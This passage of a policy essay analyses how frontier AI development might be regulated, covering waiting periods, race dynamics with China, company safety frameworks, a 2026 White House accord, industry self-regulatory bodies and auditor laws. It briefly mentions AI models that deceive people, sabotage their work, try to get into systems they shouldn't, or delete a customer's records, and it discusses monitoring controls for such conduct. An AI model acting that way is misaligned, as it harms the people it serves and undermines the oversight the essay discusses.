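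If a developer trains a new model every six months and can do nothing useful while it waits, a 14-day wait would lengthen each cycle by about 8% and a 90-day wait by about half. A company that accepted the 90-day wait alone would soon fall behind its competitors, so it makes sense that Amodei volunteered for the 14-day wait and asked Congress to impose the 90-day wait on everyone.

Andrew Yoon of the safety group CivAI told TechCrunch that even the longer waits were "too fast". Charlie Bullock of LawAI liked much of the essay but doubted that Anthropic would act on it. He said the only federal bill its lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft that would have preempted some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. A company's lobbying is better evidence of what it wants from Congress than an essay is, and Anthropic can answer Bullock fairly easily by supporting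 a bill that contains Amodei's proposals.

### How much developers spend on safety

Nobody outside the companies knows whether competition has reduced spending on safety, because developers rarely publish the figures. California, New York and Illinois require developers to have safety frameworks but do not require safety budgets.

The few available numbers are hard to compare. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an opinion article hostile to pacing, states that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. Thezvi puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year at the same rate, so the contract, at $200 million a year, would cost roughly 0.3% of revenue. This percentage is a poor measure of Anthropic's total effort, which also includes its own researchers, security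 staff and the computing power they use.

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superhuman AI. It disbanded the team in May 2024. That August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that the number of people working on the long-term safety of very powerful AI at the company had fallen from about 30 to 16. But some had resigned over disagreements with the company, and others may have continued similar work elsewhere in it, so the fall doesn't prove that competition led OpenAI to invest less in safety. Both figures are also too old to describe OpenAI in 2026.

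Safety spending would be difficult to interpret even if companies reported it honestly. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is safety work, but it may use the same methods as training the model to follow a customer's instructions, so a company could double its reported safety budget by reclassifying some of its staff.

A statute could produce better data by requiring developers to report narrower figures, such as the number of days each model spent in safety testing before release, the computing power used for those tests, and how often managers overruled the safety team's advice. Officials could compare these figures across models. If testing time kept shrinking whenever a competitor announced a release, that would be much stronger evidence of a race than anything now public.

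### Do customers, investors and courts reward safety?

Amodei believes that competition can also improve safety, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits tell him they joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, though he accepts that commercial pressure in the other direction is "very real".

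Safety practices could plausibly help a developer recruit, since skilled researchers are scarce and can choose between employers. But thezvi worries in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that some candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. He also notes that a company trying to lead by example has to stay near the frontier, which encourages its competitors to go faster.

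Customers have good reasons to prefer a safe product. A bank, for example, won't keep using an AI agent that deletes its records. The LessWrong commenter made the same objection to the race model, arguing that a team has to be safe in at least some respects to build anything effective. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic warned investors that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and business.

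Investors did not visibly punish Anthropic for its delay either. Its shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the announcement, though Tech Trenches points out that many index funds had to buy the stock that day.

Anthropic also told investors that people could sue it over harm caused by its models, as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports. The threat of a lawsuit gives developers a strong incentive to prevent ordinary accidents but a weaker one to prevent catastrophes, because shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth. Suppose Pinecrest is worth $1 trillion and its model has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, but the shareholders' expected loss is only $10 billion, so they would not want to spend more than that on removing the risk. If Saltmarsh were worth $10 billion and created the same risk, its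 shareholders would want to spend no more than $100 million.

Liability therefore does least to restrain a small challenger with little to lose, and in the race model the challenger's willingness to skimp on safety determines how safe the leader can be. Amodei wants to keep existing liability law but agrees that it isn't enough by itself.

Commercial pressure probably pushes developers to fix the problems their customers notice. It does much less to reduce dangers to other people, or dangers from models that a company uses only internally. A safety rule should concentrate on these dangers, because the market already gives companies a reason to deal with the rest.

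### What each instrument can do about a race

A statute has the clearest advantage here because it can set a minimum for every developer in the country, including those that would never join an agreement. But the minimum has to concern safety itself. The three state laws standardize disclosure while letting each company decide how safe to be, so Saltmarsh could adopt a weak framework, comply with the laws, and still put competitive pressure on Pinecrest. The FRONTIER Act would do more by letting the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for the frameworks.

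Delegation also helps because the right minimum changes as models improve. But the agency needs a way to check compliance. If Pinecrest suspects that Saltmarsh is secretly running fewer tests, it will be tempted to run fewer itself. Embedded evaluators with enough access could reassure both companies. Thezvi writes that developers have not given them as much access as employees have, partly to protect trade secrets. Evaluators who answered to the agency could verify each company's practices without revealing its methods to the others.

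The law firm Holland & Knight warns that if companies agree to slow AI development together, courts could treat the agreement as a conspiracy to restrict output or slow innovation. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits such conspiracies. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers partial protection, though it wasn't written for companies that want to delay each other's products. It requires courts to weigh a joint research venture's benefits against its harm to competition, and limits the damages if the members have notified the government.

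The Justice Department could promise not to sue over a particular agreement, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue. Only Congress can grant a full exemption. A compulsory waiting period may not require one, because companies that follow it are obeying the law rather than conspiring with one another.

The American Conservative objects that pacing would create a cartel of established developers and burden newcomers. That suspicion is reasonable when companies ask for limits on their own industry. Congress could reduce the danger by exempting small developers until they train a frontier model. It could also let companies coordinate on safety tests but not on prices, customers or release dates, since sharing a test for biological risks does little to help Pinecrest and Saltmarsh overcharge customers.

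Executive instruments are less effective at restraining a race between developers. The review under the June order is voluntary, so it delays only the developers that take part. An export-control letter like the one to Anthropic can impose a strict limit on one company, but this helps its competitors. Officials can avoid this problem by applying the same condition to all developers through government purchasing. If the Defense Department and every civilian agency refused to buy from developers that skipped certain tests, companies that wanted federal contracts would have less reason to skip them.

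The government could also make safety less of a competitive disadvantage. Armstrong and colleagues suggest directing research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage. Public money for testing tools, or help from the National Security Agency in protecting model weights, would let Pinecrest improve safety while giving up less speed. Congress would have to fund most of this, but neither Congress nor the executive branch would need new power over the companies.

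### Racing with China

A federal statute can't set a minimum for Chinese developers. If they are close behind, an American law could have the same effect as the rule that covered only Pinecrest. American companies could follow much stricter rules without being overtaken if Chinese developers are far behind. According to thezvi, Amodei believes the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

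Amodei also wants to preserve the lead by restricting chips and chipmaking equipment. The race model supports this up to a point. If enmity stays at 0.5, increasing the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 lets the leader raise its safety from 0.4 to 0.6. But if the restrictions also raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader's safety would return to 0.4. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's September essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and maintain American dominance.

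In a newer model from researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, losing control of AI can harm a country more than winning the race would benefit it. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four possible outcomes. Both countries may pause willingly, both may race, each may want to pause but fear that the other won't, or the leader may pause while the other country races to catch up. In the last case, the country behind stops racing when it comes to believe a catastrophe would be very harmful, not when its chip supply falls.

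The two models lead to different policy recommendations because they address different questions. Armstrong and colleagues ask how careful the leader can be and still stay ahead, and export controls help it be more careful. The newer model is about what would make the other country slow down too. Sharing evidence of accidents could help, even if neither government trusted the other. Amodei has welcomed the hotline for reporting AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September. But President Trump's belief that "whoever wins AI wins" makes agreement less likely, because a larger prize gives both countries more reason to race.

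Any agreement would also have to be verifiable. The New Indian Express compares the problem to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where the other side couldn't reliably detect them. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering users' questions. Governments could count large data centres and chips more easily than measure self-improvement, so a first agreement might have to limit or monitor the data centres and chips.

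The president negotiates with China and can sign an executive agreement faster than the Senate can approve a treaty. Congress could make the American side of a deal more credible by writing it into law. For example, a statute could require a 14-day wait before companies used a new model to build its successor, and raise it to 90 days once the government had verified that Chinese developers faced the same limit. American companies would then know that the longer wait applied only if their Chinese competitors had to wait too, and China would gain something by accepting inspections. However, if Congress let the president decide whether China was complying, a president who opposed any slowdown might never start the longer wait.

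## How company self-governance fits with formal regulation

Anthropic could adopt its 14-day wait without a vote or a comment period because the rule applies only to Anthropic. It could lengthen the wait next week if it were worried about a new model. It could also drop the wait, and nobody outside the company could stop it from doing so.

Two of the main arguments for self-governance, in which developers set their own rules individually or together, are speed and knowledge. Thomas (2026) argues in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that much of what a regulator needs to know about a model is either a trade secret or practical understanding that engineers never write down.

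Companies can also try out a rule before a legislature makes it compulsory. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. When California required large developers to publish frameworks two years later, legislators could see from about a dozen existing ones which commitments companies had been willing to make. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, add that a company with a voluntary policy can pursue aims other than reducing its legal risk. Under a legal duty, its lawyers may care more about what would satisfy a court than about what would make the model safer.

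### From a test result to a safeguard

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes an ideal safety framework based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

Pinecrest, the fictional developer, would start by listing the ways its model could cause a catastrophe and working out how each might happen. For example, someone might use the model to make a pathogen.

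Pinecrest then sets a risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept. Suppose it decides that its model should cause no more than 0.001 biological attacks a year on average, or one every thousand years.

Pinecrest can't measure future attacks, so it uses a test result as a proxy. It treats a model as adding almost nothing to the risk if untrained people using the model get past a difficult laboratory step in fewer than 2% of attempts. For a model at or above 2%, Pinecrest assumes that 200 people a year would try to misuse it, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. Without safeguards, that would result in 0.02 attacks a year, or 20 times the tolerance.

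The safeguards therefore have to stop at least 95% of attempts. Pinecrest sets its target at 98% to leave a safety margin. Stelling and colleagues call the 2% figure a "key risk indicator" threshold and the 98% figure a "key control indicator" threshold. The company must meet the control threshold if a model reaches the risk threshold.

Suppose the new model scores 3%. Pinecrest hires testers to try to get past its filters, which stop only 90% of the attempts. The expected number of attacks would be 0.002 a year, twice the tolerance, so Pinecrest has to hold the model back until the filters improve. It also has to protect the model's weights, because a thief could run the model without any filters. After release it has to keep testing, since users may find new ways around the safeguards.

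Any of these numbers could be wrong. If 2,000 people a year tried to misuse the model, rather than 200, the safeguards would have to stop 99.5% of attempts. A biologist or a police force could tell Pinecrest that 200 was too low only if the company had published the figure. If Pinecrest promised only to keep risk at an "acceptable" level, nobody could say which assumption was mistaken.

### Have companies kept their promises?

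The earliest large test of self-governance is the commitments that President Biden's White House obtained from companies in 2023. Seven companies signed in July and eight more in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Their eight promises included testing models for dangerous capabilities, protecting unreleased model weights and reporting publicly on what their systems could and couldn't do.

Wang and colleagues turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the wording of the commitments. They then searched the documents each company had published by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and news reports. A company scored a point on a question if its documents showed that it had taken the action described.

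The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83% and Apple worst with 13%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

These figures measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Companies have good reason not to publish how they guard their weights, and they had promised public reporting under only one of the eight commitments. Some promises also made little sense for some signatories, such as firms that mostly don't develop models. So the 17% average doesn't show that most companies left their weights unprotected, only that the public couldn't check, since the White House had never set up a way to monitor the commitments.

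Even a high score doesn't prove that the commitments changed anything. The six highest-scoring companies were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for large developers. They may have scored well because they already had safety teams and published technical reports. Wang and colleagues recommend that, six months after making a commitment, companies report what they have done, partly to show whether they changed their behaviour.

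At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies made a more specific promise. They agreed to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds. By November 2025, eight of the twenty, including all three Chinese signatories, had still not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Publishing a document is easy to do and to check, so this is a worse failure than a low score on weight security.

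Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks that did exist against 65 criteria. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers work for SaferAI, which rates developers' risk management, and their standard was demanding for such a young industry. Their comparison between companies is more useful. A developer that adopted the best practice any of the twelve had written down for each criterion would have scored 54%.

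| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from combining the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as audits and board oversight | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting thresholds | 17% | 39% |

Companies could improve most easily on governance, because banks and airlines worked out long ago how to separate the people who take risks from the people who check them. Yet seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit.

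Thresholds are a harder problem. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the step that determined all of Pinecrest's later numbers. Frameworks also used phrases such as "may consider" for serious decisions like pausing development. This wording gives a company room to respond to surprises, but it also means that almost nothing the company does would break its promise.

Stelling and colleagues judged only the documents, and a company might behave better or worse than its document suggests. Their results also predate several changes, including Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pause pledge. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, tries to measure conduct more broadly in its AI Safety Index. In December 2025 its expert reviewers gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies, including Meta and xAI, got a D or D−.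 Developers may question the institute's standards because it has called for a halt to work on superintelligence, but the institute and Stelling's team both ranked Anthropic first using different methods.

### The White House accord of September 2026

President Trump obtained new promises on 29 September 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon had signed the 2023 commitments but did not sign the accord.

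The companies agreed to four layers of control, which National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* compares with the systems that banks and public companies already use:

- Internal controls that monitor a model during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and for attempts to get into systems it shouldn't.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again.
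- An independent committee of the board that receives both sets of reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

In theory, this addresses the governance gap that Stelling and colleagues found. An engineer who thinks a model is unsafe has little power over a chief executive who wants to release it, but directors who receive an auditor's written warning would find it harder to claim later that they hadn't known.

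However, the accord sets no minimum qualifications for auditors, no test of their independence and no requirement to publish their findings. It also doesn't specify what a board committee must do with bad news. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells AI assurance services, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but the problem is real because the accord lets companies choose and pay their own auditors. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would have the same conflict of interest.

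It was also unclear at first who in government would follow up. Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Five days later he announced the Super Intelligence Force, which adopted its charter in mid-October, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. On 3 December the task force and the companies set deadlines for four of the accord's main goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

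By 31 December 2026 the companies are to form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce how they will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim to" have a board committee meet to review compliance, CNA reported. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards they would audit against, and a committee that met before the standards were set might have little to review.

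The deadlines still make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments. In January, a reporter can ask each company to name its auditor. It will be much harder to find out whether the auditor saw everything it needed, because each company sets its own standards and can keep the report private. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for every frontier developer, told the Associated Press that oversight is also getting harder as models grow more powerful.

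### Publishing the rules

The accord itself says that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." A legislature can do this in several ways, which differ in who decides how safe a model has to be.

| Approach | What a developer must do | Example | Who decides what is safe enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore company rules | Obey the government's own rule | The proposed ban on superintelligence | Legislators or officials |
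| Require publication | Publish a framework | SB 53 | The developer |
| Enforce promises | Keep to what it published | SB 53's fines; consumer-protection law | The developer, when it writes the promise |
| Supervise an industry body | Join the body and obey its rules | FINRA in finance | The body, if an agency approves |

A legislature can reasonably ignore company policies when it already knows what it wants to require. For example, it can require companies to report an accident within 72 hours without first studying twelve company frameworks. But it would be more likely to make a mistake if it chose the laboratory test for pathogens without looking at the tests developers use.

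A law that requires publication, as California's SB 53 does, can reach companies that never kept their Seoul promise. It also helps the better developers put pressure on the rest, because once one company commits to hiring outside testers, its competitors can't easily claim that this is impractical. But publication exposes weak frameworks without requiring companies to improve them. The twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues scored had all published frameworks, and the median score was 18%.

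### Fining a company for breaking its own rules

SB 53 also lets California fine large developers for violating their own frameworks, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company had treated as a "High" cybersecurity risk. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards in case such a model deceived people or sabotaged their work, and that the company had released it without them. OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also act by itself for long periods. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said it had complied with the law. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

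The Midas Project could make this accusation only because OpenAI had published both its framework and a report on the model. In that respect the law worked as its supporters had hoped. But if a court had to choose between two plausible readings of a company's policy, the company would have a good chance of avoiding a fine.

Federal consumer-protection law offers another route, which doesn't require an AI statute. In 2020, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the video-call company Zoom of falsely claiming to offer end-to-end encryption. Zoom settled without paying a fine but had to set up a security programme. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can fine one that later breaks an order. Facebook agreed to a privacy order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating that order.

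If Pinecrest told customers that independent experts had tested its model for biological risks when nobody had, the FTC would have a straightforward case. The case would be much weaker if Pinecrest had only promised to "consider" outside testing. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, might also be reluctant to sue a company over an agreement that the president had signed. He helps lead the task force working with the companies on the accord, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). State attorneys general can bring similar cases under their own laws and have less reason to hesitate.

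A side effect of enforcing promises is that the companies that promise most take on the most legal risk. WilmerHale now advises companies to "think carefully before making voluntary commitments" and to make sure these match what they tell Congress and regulators. The advice is sound, but frameworks may become vaguer if every developer follows it. For example, Pinecrest's lawyers would probably ask it to replace the 98% target with "appropriate safeguards".

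Legislators can prevent this by setting a minimum standard for all frameworks, or by letting an agency set one, as the FRONTIER Act would. If a company had to include a numerical target for its safeguards, it couldn't protect itself by leaving the number out.

### An industry body that answers to an agency

Supervised self-regulation would go further. An industry body would write binding rules for all developers and punish violators. A government agency would approve the rules and could overrule the body. The usual American model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates the firms that buy and sell securities for customers.

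Congress made industry bodies part of securities regulation in the 1930s, under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A brokerage firm can't opt out of FINRA, which has more than 3,000 member firms. The industry funds its $1.3 billion budget, but most of FINRA's directors must come from outside the industry.

According to Thomas, FINRA can put a minor rule change into effect immediately, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. A major change needs public comment and the SEC's approval before it takes effect, which often takes a few months. FINRA inspects its members and can fine, suspend or permanently bar them. A member can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

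Thomas proposes a similar body for AI. Congress would create a new supervising agency, which would recognise the Frontier Model Forum as the industry body. Congress would also require every developer above certain thresholds for computation, revenue and research spending to join the Forum. When Thomas wrote in April 2026, every major American developer except xAI was already a member.

If Pinecrest's model scored above the body's threshold on a test for biological risk, Pinecrest would have to run further tests and submit the results before release. If it released the model without doing so, the body could suspend the model and fine the company. If the body did nothing, the agency could sue. Pinecrest could accept the delay because its rival Saltmarsh would have to follow the same rule.

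Google made a related proposal in July 2026, which Frazier and Walker (2026) discussed on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare. Kent Walker, who runs Google's global affairs, described a Frontier AI Regulatory Organization funded by industry and overseen by the federal government. It could match what companies pay computer scientists and revise its tests every few months. It would cover models based on their capabilities, because Walker thinks computation thresholds miss small but capable ones. Government agencies would continue their classified testing alongside it.

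These are real advantages. The Commerce Department's testing centre can't match private salaries, and a body that changes a test in a few months would fall only about one doubling of model ability behind. But Congress would first need to pass a statute for either plan. Until it did, the companies would risk antitrust liability by coordinating, and plaintiffs have already sued over an alleged agreement to pace AI development.

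### Would the members capture it?

A body whose members help write the rules is at obvious risk of the capture that George Stigler described. In 1994, for example, two economists reported that Nasdaq dealers almost never quoted many large stocks in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more, so investors paid too much. The dealers' own association was responsible for policing them, and the SEC later made it give the public more seats on its board.

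An AI body might be easier to capture than FINRA because it might have only a dozen members, some of them among the richest companies in the world. No single brokerage matters much among FINRA's 3,000. Thomas would give each developer a board seat, so with 12 developers the board would need at least 13 independent directors to outvote them. He also wants developers to lend staff to the committees that write the audit rules, so employees of the audited companies would help decide what an audit measures.

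Thomas has some good replies. Companies already influence AI policy through private lobbying, and he would move some of that influence into a process with public comments. A dozen members are also easier to watch than 3,000. He is less worried that members would use rules to keep out newcomers, since anyone training a frontier model already spends billions of dollars and could afford to comply. However, a rule doesn't have to be expensive to hurt a competitor. One that made open-weight models difficult to release would cost nothing to a company that sells only closed models, and might remove its cheapest rival.

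The most important safeguard is an agency that can tell when a proposed rule is too weak. The SEC can supervise FINRA partly because the SEC's budget is slightly larger. Congress gives the Commerce Department's testing centre $10 million a year, while an industry body could raise many times that from a dozen developers. If the agency relied on the industry body to explain every test, its approval would be a weak check on the body's rules.

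Frazier raised the opposite worry with Walker. The SEC has tightened its control over FINRA over the years, so an AI body could end up as slow as the agency it was meant to improve on. Walker agreed that its designers should learn from existing bodies but proposed no specific protection against either problem.

The courts may slow the body down anyway. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress can't give a private organisation regulatory power unless a government agency has the final say. In November 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A developer could make the same argument if the AI body suspended its model, so the statute should probably let the agency review a suspension within days.

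### California's laws on auditors

In autumn 2026 California took a more modest step with two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. The law firm Crowell & Moring describes them as creating a process for validating auditors, which the White House accord lacks.

Earlier versions of the bills suggest how this might work. As it stood in April 2026, SB 813 would have created a state commission to license independent verification organisations, according to Thomas. A developer that passed their checks could have gained some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency that took complaints about them. Legislators often change bills before passing them, so the final laws may differ from these versions.

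Thomas criticises SB 813 for giving developers no direct role in setting the standards, which he thinks would leave the commission short of information. But keeping developers out also makes the commission harder for them to capture, and it could learn what it needs by questioning their engineers without giving them a vote. His stronger criticism is that verification under the April version was voluntary, so a careless developer could choose not to apply.

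### How a cybersecurity standard became compulsory

Voluntary rules sometimes become binding, as Liu shows in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). She compares a cybersecurity standard that became compulsory for many organisations with a set of privacy principles that never did.

In 2013 President Obama ordered NIST, the federal standards institute, to write a framework for managing cybersecurity risks. NIST published it in 2014. It sorted security work into five functions (identify, protect, detect, respond and recover). Congress passed a law that year that confirmed NIST's role but kept the framework voluntary.

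Inspectors general already had to audit federal agencies' security every year. In 2016 officials reorganized the audit questions around the five functions of NIST's cybersecurity framework, so agencies got used to describing their security in NIST's terms before anyone ordered them to adopt the framework. In 2017 President Trump made the framework compulsory for agencies and gave them 90 days to report on their risks. An agency that did badly could lose part of its technology budget.

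The framework then spread to companies through government contracts. Several states, including Ohio and Utah, added an incentive by letting organisations that are sued over a data breach use their compliance with a recognised standard, such as NIST's, as a defence. Private operators of critical infrastructure still don't have to follow the framework, though many do.

### How a privacy bill found no sponsor

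The Obama administration's 2012 Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights set out seven principles to give people more control over their personal data. Companies were to turn these into voluntary codes of conduct, and Obama promised to work with Congress to put the principles into law.

In 2015 the administration published a draft bill that would have let the FTC enforce them. Companies said it would hold back innovation, while privacy groups complained that it was full of loopholes and would override stronger state laws. The bill was never introduced because no member of Congress agreed to sponsor it.

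Liu attributes the difference to the executive branch's leverage. It could audit federal agencies, cut their budgets and refuse to buy from contractors, but it had no similar power over Facebook or Google, whose money came from advertisers. This is persuasive, though two cases aren't enough to rule out other explanations. Organisations' own interests may also have mattered, since the cybersecurity framework helped them protect themselves from criminals, which most of them wanted to do anyway, while the privacy bill threatened a profitable business.

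Liu also understates how much the cybersecurity framework owed to Congress when she describes its spread as a way around slow legislation. Officials moved quickly because legislators had already given them the means to do so. The inspectors general did their audits under a federal statute, and the state defences against lawsuits are statutes too.

### Could the accord harden in the same way?

Liu thinks the federal government could repeat the cybersecurity strategy with the voluntary model reviews under the June 2026 order, because it buys a lot of AI. The same approach would suit the accord even better, because audits are easy to write into a contract. Under existing purchasing law, agencies could refuse to buy models from a developer that had no qualified outside auditor, and could ask for the auditor's report.

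A purchasing rule would miss developers with no government customers, and it would depend on officials being willing to reject a popular product. State legislators could add an incentive by giving developers a defence in court if they had passed an audit by a licensed auditor. The legislators would need to set a demanding standard first, because a weak audit would protect a careless company from lawsuits by the people it had harmed.

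The dispute over preemption, which helped end the privacy bill, could also keep Congress from turning the accord into law. But the FRONTIER Act, which contains similar requirements, already has sponsors, which the privacy bill never had. Any signatory covered by the Illinois law will need an outside auditor from 2028, even if the White House loses interest in the accord.
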